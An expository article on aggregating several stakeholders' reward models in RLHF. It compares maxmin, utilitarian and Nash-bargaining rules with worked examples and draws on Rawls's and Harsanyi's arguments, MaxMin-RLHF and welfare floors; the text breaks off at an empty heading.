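# Maximizing the worst-off stakeholder's reward, compared with utilitarian and Nash-bargaining aggregation

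## Combining several reward models into one policy

In AI alignment, preference aggregation is the problem of training one AI model on the judgments of people who disagree about how it should behave. Developers collect human judgments of a language model's responses, fit a reward model to predict those judgments, and train the language model to score well on it. One reward model is enough when people broadly agree, but when they don't, developers can fit a separate one for each person or group, and they then need a rule for turning the scores into one decision.

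Three rules for combining reward models recur in the research. The maxmin, or egalitarian, rule maximizes the lowest stakeholder score. The utilitarian rule maximizes the total score. The Nash rule, named for John Nash's theory of bargaining, maximizes the product of the stakeholders' gains over a fallback outcome. A stakeholder can be any person or group with lasting preferences of its own over the model's responses. Giving each user a separate model avoids the need to combine rewards only when one user's output does not affect others. Separate models could each set a private tutor's tone, for example, but they would not settle the wording of a statement that a whole committee must sign.

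### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Leading models now go through several other kinds of training too, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as the part that deals with style and with preferences too subtle to quantify. RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions, called the reference policy. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

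First, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can describe it, which is why comparisons suit the task. OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives a score to response y on prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

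P(y beats y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points to 88 percent. To fit the model, developers minimize the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this sum, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, which causes problems when a formula combines scores from different people.

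Last comes the training of the policy itself. The developer looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

the average reward of its responses minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy π₀. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the responses that the new policy produces and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become than it was under π₀. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and unrestrained optimization ends up exploiting its errors. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

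In theory, this problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.01. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that a small error in combining people's judgments can become a large one in the finished model.

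### Why the reward models stay separate

In pooled RLHF, the usual practice, developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons and ignore who made them. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what this discards. Half of a population ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Each half values its favorite at 1, its last choice at 0, and B at 1/2, which makes B the natural compromise.

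Pooling the two halves' comparisons makes every pair a tie. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the half that likes A best choose A over B about 62 percent of the time, and people in the other half do so about 38 percent of the time, which averages to exactly 50. The figures for A over C are 73 and 27, which also average to 50, as do the figures for B over C. The pooled reward model therefore gives all three responses the same score, so policy training has no basis for choosing among them. Chance variation in a finite sample, or an arbitrary tie-break, may then lead the policy to produce A or C, which leaves half of the population with a reward of 0.

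More data of the same kind would not help, since the pooled percentages are already exact but don't show which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report the closely related result that, with only one comparison per person, nobody can tell a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preference types in the population, because they link answers from the same person.

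When the groups differ in size, the pooled reward model leans toward the larger group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that it is fitted to an average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. They also prove that the pooled model must differ from the one that would fit a given group by at least some amount, which grows as that group's share falls. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, speak of a "single majoritarian compromise", though the A, B, C example has no majority. In both cases, pooling settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody chose, and the choice of rule matters to the case for maximizing total reward.

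To keep the reward models separate, developers must know who made each comparison, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists annotator identity among the information that is often missing in practice. Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer has recorded it. Chakraborty and colleagues instead infer the groups from the comparisons with an expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between assigning data to groups and refitting each group's reward model. Separate models also leave less data for each stakeholder. Zhong and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that all the reward models use the same few underlying features and differ only in how they weight them, so one stakeholder's comparisons help to estimate the features they all share.

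### What one policy can give each stakeholder

Suppose that the reward models are ready. The value of a policy π to stakeholder i is the average reward that the policy earns under that stakeholder's reward model:

Vᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(x, y)],

where the average runs over prompts x and over the responses y that π gives to them. Every policy thus comes with a list of numbers, V(π) = (V₁, …, Vₙ), one for each stakeholder. The maxmin, utilitarian and Nash rules use this list and nothing else about the policy, apart from the fallback that the Nash rule needs.

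Some policies can be ruled out before considering fairness because they are not Pareto efficient. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy is better for someone and worse for no one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five actions and two rewards. One action is worth (0.8, 0.2), and although no other action beats it on the first reward, it is inefficient because another is worth (0.8, 0.7). Only one of the five actions is efficient. When stakeholders' interests conflict, many policies are usually efficient, and Pareto efficiency doesn't determine which of them to choose.

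A policy may also randomize, as language models ordinarily do. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the simplest way, which is to draw one of several fixed policies with set probabilities. The mixture's value list is the weighted average of the individual policies' lists, so mixing reaches every point between them, a property the survey uses in its proofs. For three responses to one prompt, the achievable values fill the triangle whose corners are the values of the three responses. Qiu and colleagues prove the general version, in which the set of achievable value lists is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid without dents or holes. Without randomization, the set may contain only scattered points.

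Zhong and colleagues restrict their analysis of reward models to deterministic policies, which give one fixed response to each prompt. Among these, the maxmin and Nash rules both select B in the A, B, C example. If policies can randomize, a coin toss between A and C is also worth 1/2 on average to each half of the population, so no rule that uses only these average values can distinguish it from B. Anyone who thinks B is clearly better must hold either that B is worth somewhat more than 1/2 to each half or that something besides average reward matters. The utilitarian rule ranks A, B and C equally even among deterministic policies, because each has a total value of 1.

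Convexity also implies, as Qiu and colleagues show, that when policies may randomize, every Pareto efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the values with all weights positive. A dispute between two efficient policies is therefore, in a sense, a dispute about weights, but agreeing on weights does not always settle it. If one action is worth (0.2, 0.8) and another (0.8, 0.2), every mixture of the two has a total of 1, so equal weights leave all of them tied. The maxmin and Nash rules both select the even mixture, worth 0.5 to each stakeholder.

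### The three rules and the family that contains them

Written out, the three rules are these:

- utilitarian: maximize V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ
- Nash: maximize (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) × … × (Vₙ − dₙ), with every factor positive
- maxmin: maximize min(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ)

The numbers d₁, …, dₙ make up the disagreement point, the values the stakeholders would get if they failed to agree. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which the rules differ. One response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, so the utilitarian rule ranks the two responses equally. With the disagreement point at zero, the product of the values for one person from each half is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so the Nash rule selects the first. Maxmin also selects the first, because its lowest value is 2 rather than 1.

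If the disagreement point is zero and all values are positive, the three rules belong to one family. Economists call it the isoelastic or power-mean family:

W(V) = [(V₁^p + V₂^p + … + Vₙ^p) / n]^(1/p), for exponents p up to 1.

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks policies the same way as the total. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product, which ranks them the same way as the Nash rule. As p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, because a negative power makes the smallest value the largest term in the sum. For the values (9, 1), the power mean is 5 at p = 1, 3 at p = 0, 1.8 at p = −1 and about 1.15 at p = −5, close to the minimum of 1.

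The exponent p sets how much more a small gain counts when it goes to a worse-off stakeholder. A gain to stakeholder i has a weight proportional to Vᵢ^(p−1). When two stakeholders have values of 9 and 1, a small gain to either counts the same under the utilitarian rule. A gain to the worse-off stakeholder counts nine times as much as a gain to the other under the Nash rule, and 81 times as much with p = −1. Under maxmin, only the gain to the worse-off stakeholder counts.

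A developer can combine the rewards for each response and train on the result, or combine the values, which are averages over many responses. The two methods are equivalent for a total but can differ for a minimum. For example, the actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) each have a minimum reward of 0.2, so combining response by response gives every mixture of them 0.2, and the benefit of alternating between them disappears. The rules above apply to values, so the even mixture scores 0.5.

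The utilitarian rule is also the easiest to compute. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes a known shortcut for weighted sums under the usual KL penalty. Once a developer has trained the best policy for each reward model separately, they can get the best policy for the weighted sum without further training by multiplying the separate policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescaling. No such formula exists for the other exponents. The paper's own method replaces the harder problem with a series of weighted-sum problems, each of which the shortcut can handle, so the extra computation is hardly a reason to reject the Nash and maxmin rules.

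### A running example

Two stakeholders must share one policy for a prompt with three possible responses, X, Y and Z. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and for now their rewards are on a common scale.

| Response | Value to stakeholder 1 | Value to stakeholder 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| Z | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 12.25 | **3.5** |

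The utilitarian rule picks X, the Nash rule picks Y, and maxmin picks Z. All three responses are Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would raise one stakeholder's reward without lowering another's.

The rules disagree because they judge two moves differently. Moving from X to Y lowers stakeholder 1's value by three points and raises stakeholder 2's by two. Moving from Y to Z lowers stakeholder 1's value by two and a half points and raises stakeholder 2's by half a point. The utilitarian rule rejects both moves because each reduces the total. Maxmin accepts both because each helps the stakeholder who has less. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two values, so proportional changes matter. It accepts the first move, in which stakeholder 1 loses a third and stakeholder 2's value triples, and rejects the second, in which stakeholder 1 loses about 42 percent and stakeholder 2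 gains about 17 percent.

Each rule still picks the same response when mixtures are allowed. The total of a mixture is an average of 10, 9 and 7, so it cannot exceed 10. Any mixture that includes X or Y gives stakeholder 2 less than 3.5, so its minimum is below Z's. For the Nash rule, shifting a share t of the probability from Y to X makes the product 18 − 3t − 6t², and shifting it to Z makes the product 18 − 4.5t − 1.25t². Both are below 18 for any positive t. Any mixture that includes both X and Z is worse for both stakeholders than some mixture of Y with X or of Y with Z, so its product is also below 18.

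X is best when stakeholder 1 has more than two fifths of the total weight, Y when the share is between one sixth and two fifths, and Z when it is below one sixth. If the exponent p varies instead and the policy must choose a single response, X is best for p above about 0.7, Y for p between about −4.1 and 0.7, and Z below that. If the policy can mix responses, the best policy changes gradually with p. A blend of X and Y is best for p between about 0.42 and 0.82. Below about −1.3, the best policy is a blend of Y and Z that moves toward Z as p falls and reaches it only in the limit.

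Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to the exponent, which decision-makers find hard to choose, and propose computing a portfolio instead. A portfolio is a set of policies that includes, for each exponent up to 1, at least one policy close to the best. X, Y and Z would make a fair portfolio, since at any exponent the best of them falls short of the best mixture by at most about 5 percent, though someone would still have to choose among the three.

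## The case for serving the worst-off stakeholder

In the running example, the maxmin rule lowers stakeholder 1's reward by two and a half points to raise stakeholder 2's by half a point. The best-known defense of such trades is in John Rawls's work of political philosophy *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which argues that a society should allow inequalities only if they improve the position of those who have least. Rawls called this the difference principle. Economists call it maximin, and AI researchers usually write maxmin.

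### Rawls's argument and its scope

Rawls supports the principle with a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing which of its members they will be. They do know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Anyone in that position has a reason to insure against ending up among the worst-off.

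Maximin takes more than a desire for some insurance to justify, because it protects against the worst outcome no matter how much is lost in the others. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, finds two further reasons for it in Rawls's book. Great caution is reasonable because a whole life is at stake, and the chances of landing in each position are too poorly defined to use in a calculation. Arrow doubts both reasons, partly because economists had already used the same thought experiment to defend utilitarianism.

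Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, defends maximin as a standard of fairness separately from its use as a rule for uncertain choices, and calls the two "two very different things". One of his reasons is that nobody earns their natural talents. He therefore treats the distribution of talents as a common asset, and being talented gives a person no claim to a larger share. Similarly, people whose preferences are common in an AI model's training data, or easy to satisfy, did nothing to deserve a better model than others get.

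The argument is somewhat weaker when applied to AI, however. Rawls meant the principle for the basic structure of society, its main political and economic institutions, and Arrow notes that it does not apply to separate decisions about who gets what. The principle also concerns liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the bases of self-respect, whereas a reward model measures how much someone likes a response. Still, a model that millions of people consult about their health or legal rights could affect these goods, and its developer sets a standing rule rather than making a single allocation. The principle seems much less relevant to a dispute over how chatty the model should be.

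Chakraborty and colleagues take their version of the rule from the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, where the rule is to maximize the minimum utility of society's members. Utility is closer to reward than Rawls's list of goods is, so this version is easier to apply to a language model. However, Sen argued in the 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that utilitarian equality, equality of total utility and Rawlsian equality all have serious limitations. The label "egalitarian" can mislead, since maxmin does not aim at equal values. It ranks a response worth (9, 3.5) above one worth (3, 3) because the lowest value is higher.

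### One model that everyone can accept

A more practical argument starts from the fact that all stakeholders have to live with the same model. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) observe in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* that many high-stakes AI systems go into use only if they meet every stakeholder's own minimum standard. In their formal model, stakeholder i accepts any policy whose value Vᵢ is at least a threshold τᵢ.

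Randomizing among options can make agreement possible. In one example, three stakeholders consider three options, each of which at least one stakeholder rejects on its own. A lottery that uses the options 25, 60 and 15 percent of the time satisfies everyone, giving the stakeholders values of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32 against thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. But if two stakeholders each insist on a different option at least 60 percent of the time, no lottery can satisfy both, and the developer has to find new options.

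A policy is acceptable to everyone exactly when the smallest of the margins Vᵢ − τᵢ is zero or more. Maximizing the smallest margin therefore finds an acceptable policy whenever one exists. The utilitarian rule can pick an unacceptable policy even when an acceptable one exists. If both stakeholders in the running example require at least 3, it still picks X, which stakeholder 2 rejects. The test for acceptability doesn't need rewards on a common scale, because changing the units of one stakeholder's rewards never turns a positive margin into a negative one.

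This is a good argument for making sure that everyone reaches their threshold, but it doesn't support maxmin beyond that point. If everyone's threshold is 3, both Y and Z are acceptable, so the need for agreement gives no reason to move from Y to Z.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF, developed by Chakraborty and colleagues, has two stages. In the first, an expectation-maximization algorithm infers the groups and their reward models. The developer fixes the number of groups and starts with one provisional reward model for each. For each person, the algorithm computes the probability of their recorded choices under each reward model by multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities of those choices. If one model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.336 and 0.12, so the algorithm assigns the person to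 the first model's group. It then refits each reward model to the comparisons from its current members, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. The data must still show which comparisons came from the same person.

The second stage trains the policy to maximize

min(V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where each V is now the value to a group. Every round has the same steps:

1. Estimate each group's value under the current policy.
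2. Find the group with the lowest value.
3. Update the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy. The update uses proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

If training in the running example starts from a policy that gives X, Y and Z equally often, then, ignoring the penalty, stakeholder 1 gets about 6.2 and stakeholder 2 about 2.5. The update therefore raises stakeholder 2's value by shifting probability toward Z. Stakeholder 2 remains worse off under every mixture that includes X or Y, so the updates keep shifting probability toward Z until the policy always gives it. Training is less smooth when the best policy is a mixture. With actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), the worse-off stakeholder changes whenever the policy crosses the even mixture, so the policy swings back and forth unless the steps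 get smaller.

### What the theorem proves

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate this method with a theorem that carries their bound on the pooled reward model's error over to the trained policy. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between what the group would get from a policy trained for it alone and what it gets from the pooled policy, judging both by the group's own reward model and subtracting the KL penalty. The theorem gives a lower bound on this gap that is proportional to

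ε · (1 − η).

Here η is the group's share of the data, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. It is based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. With more groups, it is the group's distance from some comparison group minus the largest distance of any other group from that comparison group, and the theorem applies only if this difference is positive. The bound rises with a group's distinctiveness and falls as its share grows. For example, cutting the share from a half to a tenth raises the factor 1 − η from 0.5 to 0.9.

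The theorem is an argument against pooling, but it doesn't support maxmin over the utilitarian or Nash rule. The theorem's gap arises because the pooled reward model misrepresents the group, and any rule that uses separate, accurate reward models avoids that error. The experiments have the same limit, since they compare MaxMin-RLHF with pooled training.

Maxmin does not eliminate alignment gaps either. Any policy shared by people who want different things leaves someone short of their own best. In the running example, the highest possible reward is 9 for stakeholder 1 and 3.5 for stakeholder 2. X leaves stakeholder 2 short by 2.5 points, while Z, the maxmin choice, leaves stakeholder 1 short by 5.5, the largest gap under any of the three responses. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning accurate reward models does not settle how one policy should serve everybody, and they introduce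 maxmin as a separate, ethical choice.

### Maxmin as a weighted sum

Maxmin looks very different from maximizing a total, but the two are closely related. Take any weights λ₁, …, λₙ that are zero or more and add up to 1. A weighted average of the stakeholder values can't be lower than the lowest value, and it equals the lowest value when all the weight is on the stakeholder who has it. Therefore

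min(V₁, …, Vₙ) = min over λ of (λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ).

The maxmin rule can then be pictured as a game. A developer chooses the policy to make the weighted average high, and an opponent chooses the weights to make it low. In general, it matters who moves first. But the achievable value lists form a convex set and the weighted average is linear in both the values and the weights, so the minimax theorem applies and the order makes no difference:

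max over π of min over λ of Σ λᵢVᵢ(π) = min over λ of max over π of Σ λᵢVᵢ(π).

Let v be this common number and λ* the opponent's best weights. By the right-hand side, no policy has a weighted average above v at λ*. The lowest value under the maxmin policy is v, so the policy's weighted average is at least v at any weights. At λ* it must be exactly v. The maxmin policy therefore maximizes the weighted average at λ*, and λ* gives no weight to anyone whose value is above the minimum.

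In the running example, Z has a weighted average of 3.5 at any weights, so the opponent cannot push the best weighted average below 3.5. To get it down to 3.5, the opponent must choose weights at which neither X nor Y beats Z, which requires giving stakeholder 2 a weight of at least 5/6. Choosing Z therefore amounts to counting one point for stakeholder 2 as worth at least five for stakeholder 1.

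A utilitarian could choose the same weights, but would normally have to justify them before knowing which responses are available. Under maxmin, the weights follow from the available responses. Defenders can say that this directs attention to whoever needs it. Critics can reply that nobody has argued for the five-to-one ratio itself.

The weighted form also makes maxmin easier to compute. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) starts with a separately trained policy for each reward model. It searches for the opponent's best weights, then combines the policies using the known shortcut for weighted sums, which requires no further reinforcement learning.

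Xiong and Singh's projection method finds the weights geometrically. It starts with a target, such as "every stakeholder gets at least c", which defines a set of acceptable value lists. Each round, the method finds the shortest route from the current average values to this set and uses the direction of that route as the weights. It then solves the resulting weighted-sum problem and adds the new policy to the average. With c = 3.5 and equal starting weights, the running example first yields X, worth (9, 1). Only stakeholder 2 is below the target, so every later round puts all the weight on stakeholder 2 and yields Z. After ten rounds, the average policy is worth 3.25 to stakeholder 2, and the shortfall keeps shrinking.

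The developer has to guess c, but small mistakes do limited harm. If c* is the true maxmin value and there are m stakeholders, Xiong and Singh prove that the lowest value of the resulting policy is at least c* − (√m + 1) · |c* − c|. For two stakeholders, an error of half a point in c leaves the lowest value at most about 1.2 points below c*. The actual loss can be much smaller. With c set at 4 in the running example, the method would produce a policy whose lowest value is about 3.42.

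Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use the game differently, without separate reward models. They build on direct preference optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons and infers an implied reward from how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Each group's loss measures how badly the policy predicts that group's choices, and training minimizes the largest loss. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from one group and raises that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, so groups that keep doing badly gain influence. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1 and updates the policy in proportion to the group's weight. Because small groups come up less often, the algorithm scales up their updates.

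This resembles maxmin over stakeholder values but solves a different problem, for two reasons. First, a large loss does not always mean the policy serves a group badly. If a group's members choose at random, no policy can bring their average loss below about 0.69, and the algorithm may keep adding weight to a group it cannot help. Second, Ramesh and colleagues put the group's identity in the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. They show that in the ideal case, the best policy for the worst-off group is then the same as the ordinary optimum, since each group can have its own best answers. Focusing on the worst group still helps when data or model capacity is limited, but it doesn't settle what to do when everyone must share one response.

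### Average first, or take the minimum first

It matters whether we average before or after taking the minimum, across prompts as well as across responses to a single prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On one, the model can give a response worth (1, 0) or a compromise worth (0.4, 0.4). On the other, it can give a response worth (0, 1) or the same compromise.

MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the minimum of the stakeholders' average rewards, so it would favor stakeholder 1 on one prompt and stakeholder 2 on the other, giving each an average of 0.5. Maximizing the average of the per-prompt minimums would instead lead to a compromise on both prompts, because a one-sided response gives one stakeholder 0, while the compromise gives each 0.4.

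Taking turns is better for both stakeholders here, and it fits Rawls's view that the principle should govern lasting arrangements rather than individual allocations. But taking turns assumes that a good answer today makes up for a bad one yesterday. That is plausible when a bad answer merely has the wrong tone or length. If a reward of 0 represents an answer that humiliates someone or puts them in danger, a developer has reason to prefer the compromise on every prompt.

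The benefit also depends on how often each prompt comes up. If the prompt that can favor stakeholder 1 comes up 90 percent of the time, the best arrangement favors stakeholder 2 on the rare prompt and mostly compromises on the common one. Each stakeholder then gets 0.42, barely more than it would from always compromising.

A group can have a high average reward even if the model does badly on some prompts or for some members. MaxMin-RLHF protects the group with the lowest average, so a badly served individual in a well-served group gets no protection. Smaller groups would reduce this problem but leave less data for each reward model.

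### Small gains at any price

The economist John Harsanyi, maximin's most prominent critic, argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the principle leads to absurd decisions. Under maximin, any gain to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to others, as long as the loss doesn't leave them worse off than that person. In Arrow's example, maximin seems to require medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but are so expensive that they reduce everyone else to poverty.

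A small change to the running example shows the same thing. If Z were worth (3.01, 3.01), maxmin would still choose it over Y, which is worth (6, 3). Stakeholder 1 would lose 2.99 points so that stakeholder 2 could gain 0.01.

Rawls replied that such cases do not come up in practice. He assumed that societies are "close-knit", so that when the better-off do better, the worst-off benefit too. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He also pointed out that if the assumption were true, maximin and the utilitarian rule would lead to the same policies. Rawls's reply is even weaker for language models, because a response that is better for one stakeholder need not be better for another, and separate reward models are only worth having when stakeholders' interests conflict.

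Leximin, the lexical form of the principle, does not help here either. As Shenoy and Martin describe Rawls's version, it first maximizes the welfare of the worst-off, then breaks ties by the welfare of the second worst-off, and continues up to the best-off. This corrects a flaw in plain maxmin, which ranks responses worth (3.5, 3.5) and (5, 3.5) equally, although the second is better for one stakeholder and worse for nobody. Leximin chooses the second. But it uses the welfare of the better-off only to break ties, so it would also take 2.99 points from a better-off stakeholder to give the worst-off a hundredth of a point.

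Defenders of maxmin can accept large losses to others for a small gain to the worst-off when those people are desperate. Many people would give up a lot to relieve severe suffering even slightly. That defense is hard to make when the worst-off person only finds a model's answers a little dull, so the case for maxmin depends on what the rewards measure and how bad the lowest values are.

### The stakeholder whom no policy can satisfy

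Suppose a third stakeholder joins the running example and values X, Y and Z at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their value is the lowest under every policy, so maxmin picks X, their favorite. Compared with Z, the third stakeholder gains 0.2 points and stakeholder 2 loses 2.5. In the weighted form, all the weight goes to the third stakeholder. Wang and colleagues warn of this case, in which one reward model gives the lowest score on every response and largely determines the policy.

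One solution is to subtract β · log E[exp(r/β)] from each stakeholder's rewards before taking the minimum, where E is the average over the reference policy's responses. For the adjusted rewards, the average of exp(r/β) is 1 for every stakeholder, so one stakeholder's rewards cannot be lower than another's on every response.

Another remedy is to compare stakeholders by how far each falls short of their own best possible reward, the quantity that Chakraborty and colleagues use to define the alignment gap. The third stakeholder's shortfall is never more than 0.2, so it no longer determines the outcome. The policy with the smallest maximum shortfall chooses X and Y half the time each, which leaves stakeholders 1 and 2 each 1.5 points short.

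But measuring shortfalls changes whom the rule protects. Stakeholder 2 gets 2 points from the new policy instead of the 3.5 that Z provides, because stakeholder 1 can reach 9 and so can fall further short. Protection shifts from people who could never get much reward to people who could get a lot. That is reasonable if a low reward only reflects a grudging way of answering comparisons. If the third stakeholder is in fact badly off under every policy, a Rawlsian would say that the rule should protect them, and that measuring shortfalls removes the reason for adopting the rule.

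### Low only by mistake

Reward models contain errors, and Wang and colleagues point out that a poorly estimated one can still do harm under MaxMin-RLHF. Taking the minimum makes this worse because it tends to select the reward model with the largest downward error. If ten groups have the same true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 1.5 too low on average. The mean of the ten estimates is unbiased, and its standard deviation is only about 0.3.

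Small groups supply less data, so estimates of their reward vary more and are more often the lowest by chance. When this happens, training pushes the policy to satisfy the least reliable reward model. An estimate that is too high can also hide a group that needs help.

Even an error that is the same for every response can change the maxmin choice. If the developer's reward model scores stakeholder 1's reward 6 points too low, the totals for X, Y and Z all fall by 6, so the utilitarian choice stays the same. But the maxmin choice moves from Z to a mixture of 60 percent X and 40 percent Y, which serves stakeholder 1 at the expense of the stakeholder who is actually worst off.

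One safeguard is to limit how much weight the lowest group can receive. Ramesh and colleagues concede that optimizing for the worst group may be "overly conservative" and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise with the standard objective. Such a compromise also limits the influence of a faulty reward model, but it gives less protection to a group that really is worst off.

### Welfare floors

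A developer can protect the worst-off without making their reward the only goal. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set a minimum value, or floor, for each stakeholder and maximize the weighted total among the policies that respect every floor:

maximize w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ, subject to Vᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i.

They prove that the solution also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum in which stakeholder i has the weight wᵢ + ηᵢ. The extra weight ηᵢ is never negative and is zero for anyone whose value is above the floor. Like maxmin, the method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise do badly, but only as much as they need to reach the floor.

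The running example shows how raising the floor for every stakeholder lowers total reward. With equal weights and no floor, the best policy is X, with a total of 10. A floor of 2 leads to an even mixture of X and Y with a total of 9.5, and a floor of 3 leads to Y with a total of 9. Up to this point, each point added to the floor lowers the total by half a point. Raising the floor from 3 to 3.5 leads to Z and lowers the total to 7, a loss of four points for each point added. A developer who can see these tradeoffs can stop at Y, while maxmin always chooses Z to gain the last half point.

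The floor on each person's welfare can be set at several meaningful levels. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to choosing at random between two options, so a floor of zero ensures that nobody is worse off than under a random model. A floor can also limit each person's loss to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained, so that a person whose welfare is low under every policy doesn't make the floor impossible to meet. Setting the floor at the maxmin value restricts the choice to maxmin policies, and maximizing total welfare then picks a Pareto efficient one, provided that everyone has some weight in the total.

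Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Maximizing the total left some of them worse off than a random model would have. Floors removed the harm below the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. This drop was due to a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, so Harsanyi's worry that protecting a few people can take too much from everyone else applies to floors as well. But a developer can lower a floor if it reduces average welfare too much.

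Floors also weaken Rawls's case for maximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the maximin rule of choice could not by itself justify the difference principle against a mixed view. Such a view protects basic liberties, provides some form of equal opportunity, guarantees an adequate social minimum and otherwise promotes utility. Extreme caution makes sense when the alternatives might be intolerable, but an adequate minimum rules that out. Preferring maxmin to a floor therefore requires believing that the worst-off should come first even when they already have enough.

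Setting a floor on each stakeholder's reward requires deciding how much is enough, and maxmin avoids that decision. If the floor is too high, no policy can meet it, and if it is too low, it protects nobody. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that setting the floor gives power to whoever sets it, and they leave open who that should be.

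## The case for maximizing total reward

Maximin and welfare floors both give extra weight to people who would otherwise get little. The utilitarian rule counts a point of reward the same whoever receives it, so in the running example it picks X, which gives one stakeholder 9 and the other 1. Utilitarians from Jeremy Bentham onward mostly took it for granted that welfare should be added up. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Harsanyi gave the first compelling arguments for adding, two decades before he attacked maximin.

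### An observer who could be anyone

Harsanyi's first argument, from 1953, resembles Rawls's original position but predates *A Theory of Justice* by 18 years. Harsanyi imagines a rational and sympathetic observer who compares outcomes as if equally likely to take anyone's place. He assumes that the morally better outcome is the one this observer would prefer, and that the observer would have a person's tastes when in that person's place.

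Harsanyi holds that a rational observer follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Such an observer values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With n people, the observer has a 1/n chance of being each of them, and so ranks outcomes by average utility. For a fixed population, ranking by total utility gives the same order. In the running example, the observer values X at 5, Y at 4.5 and Z at 3.5.

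Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Harsanyi and Rawls ask the same question but use different decision theories to answer it. Rawls's worry that the chances of landing in each position are poorly defined matters little here, because a developer with a list of stakeholders can count them.

### The aggregation theorem

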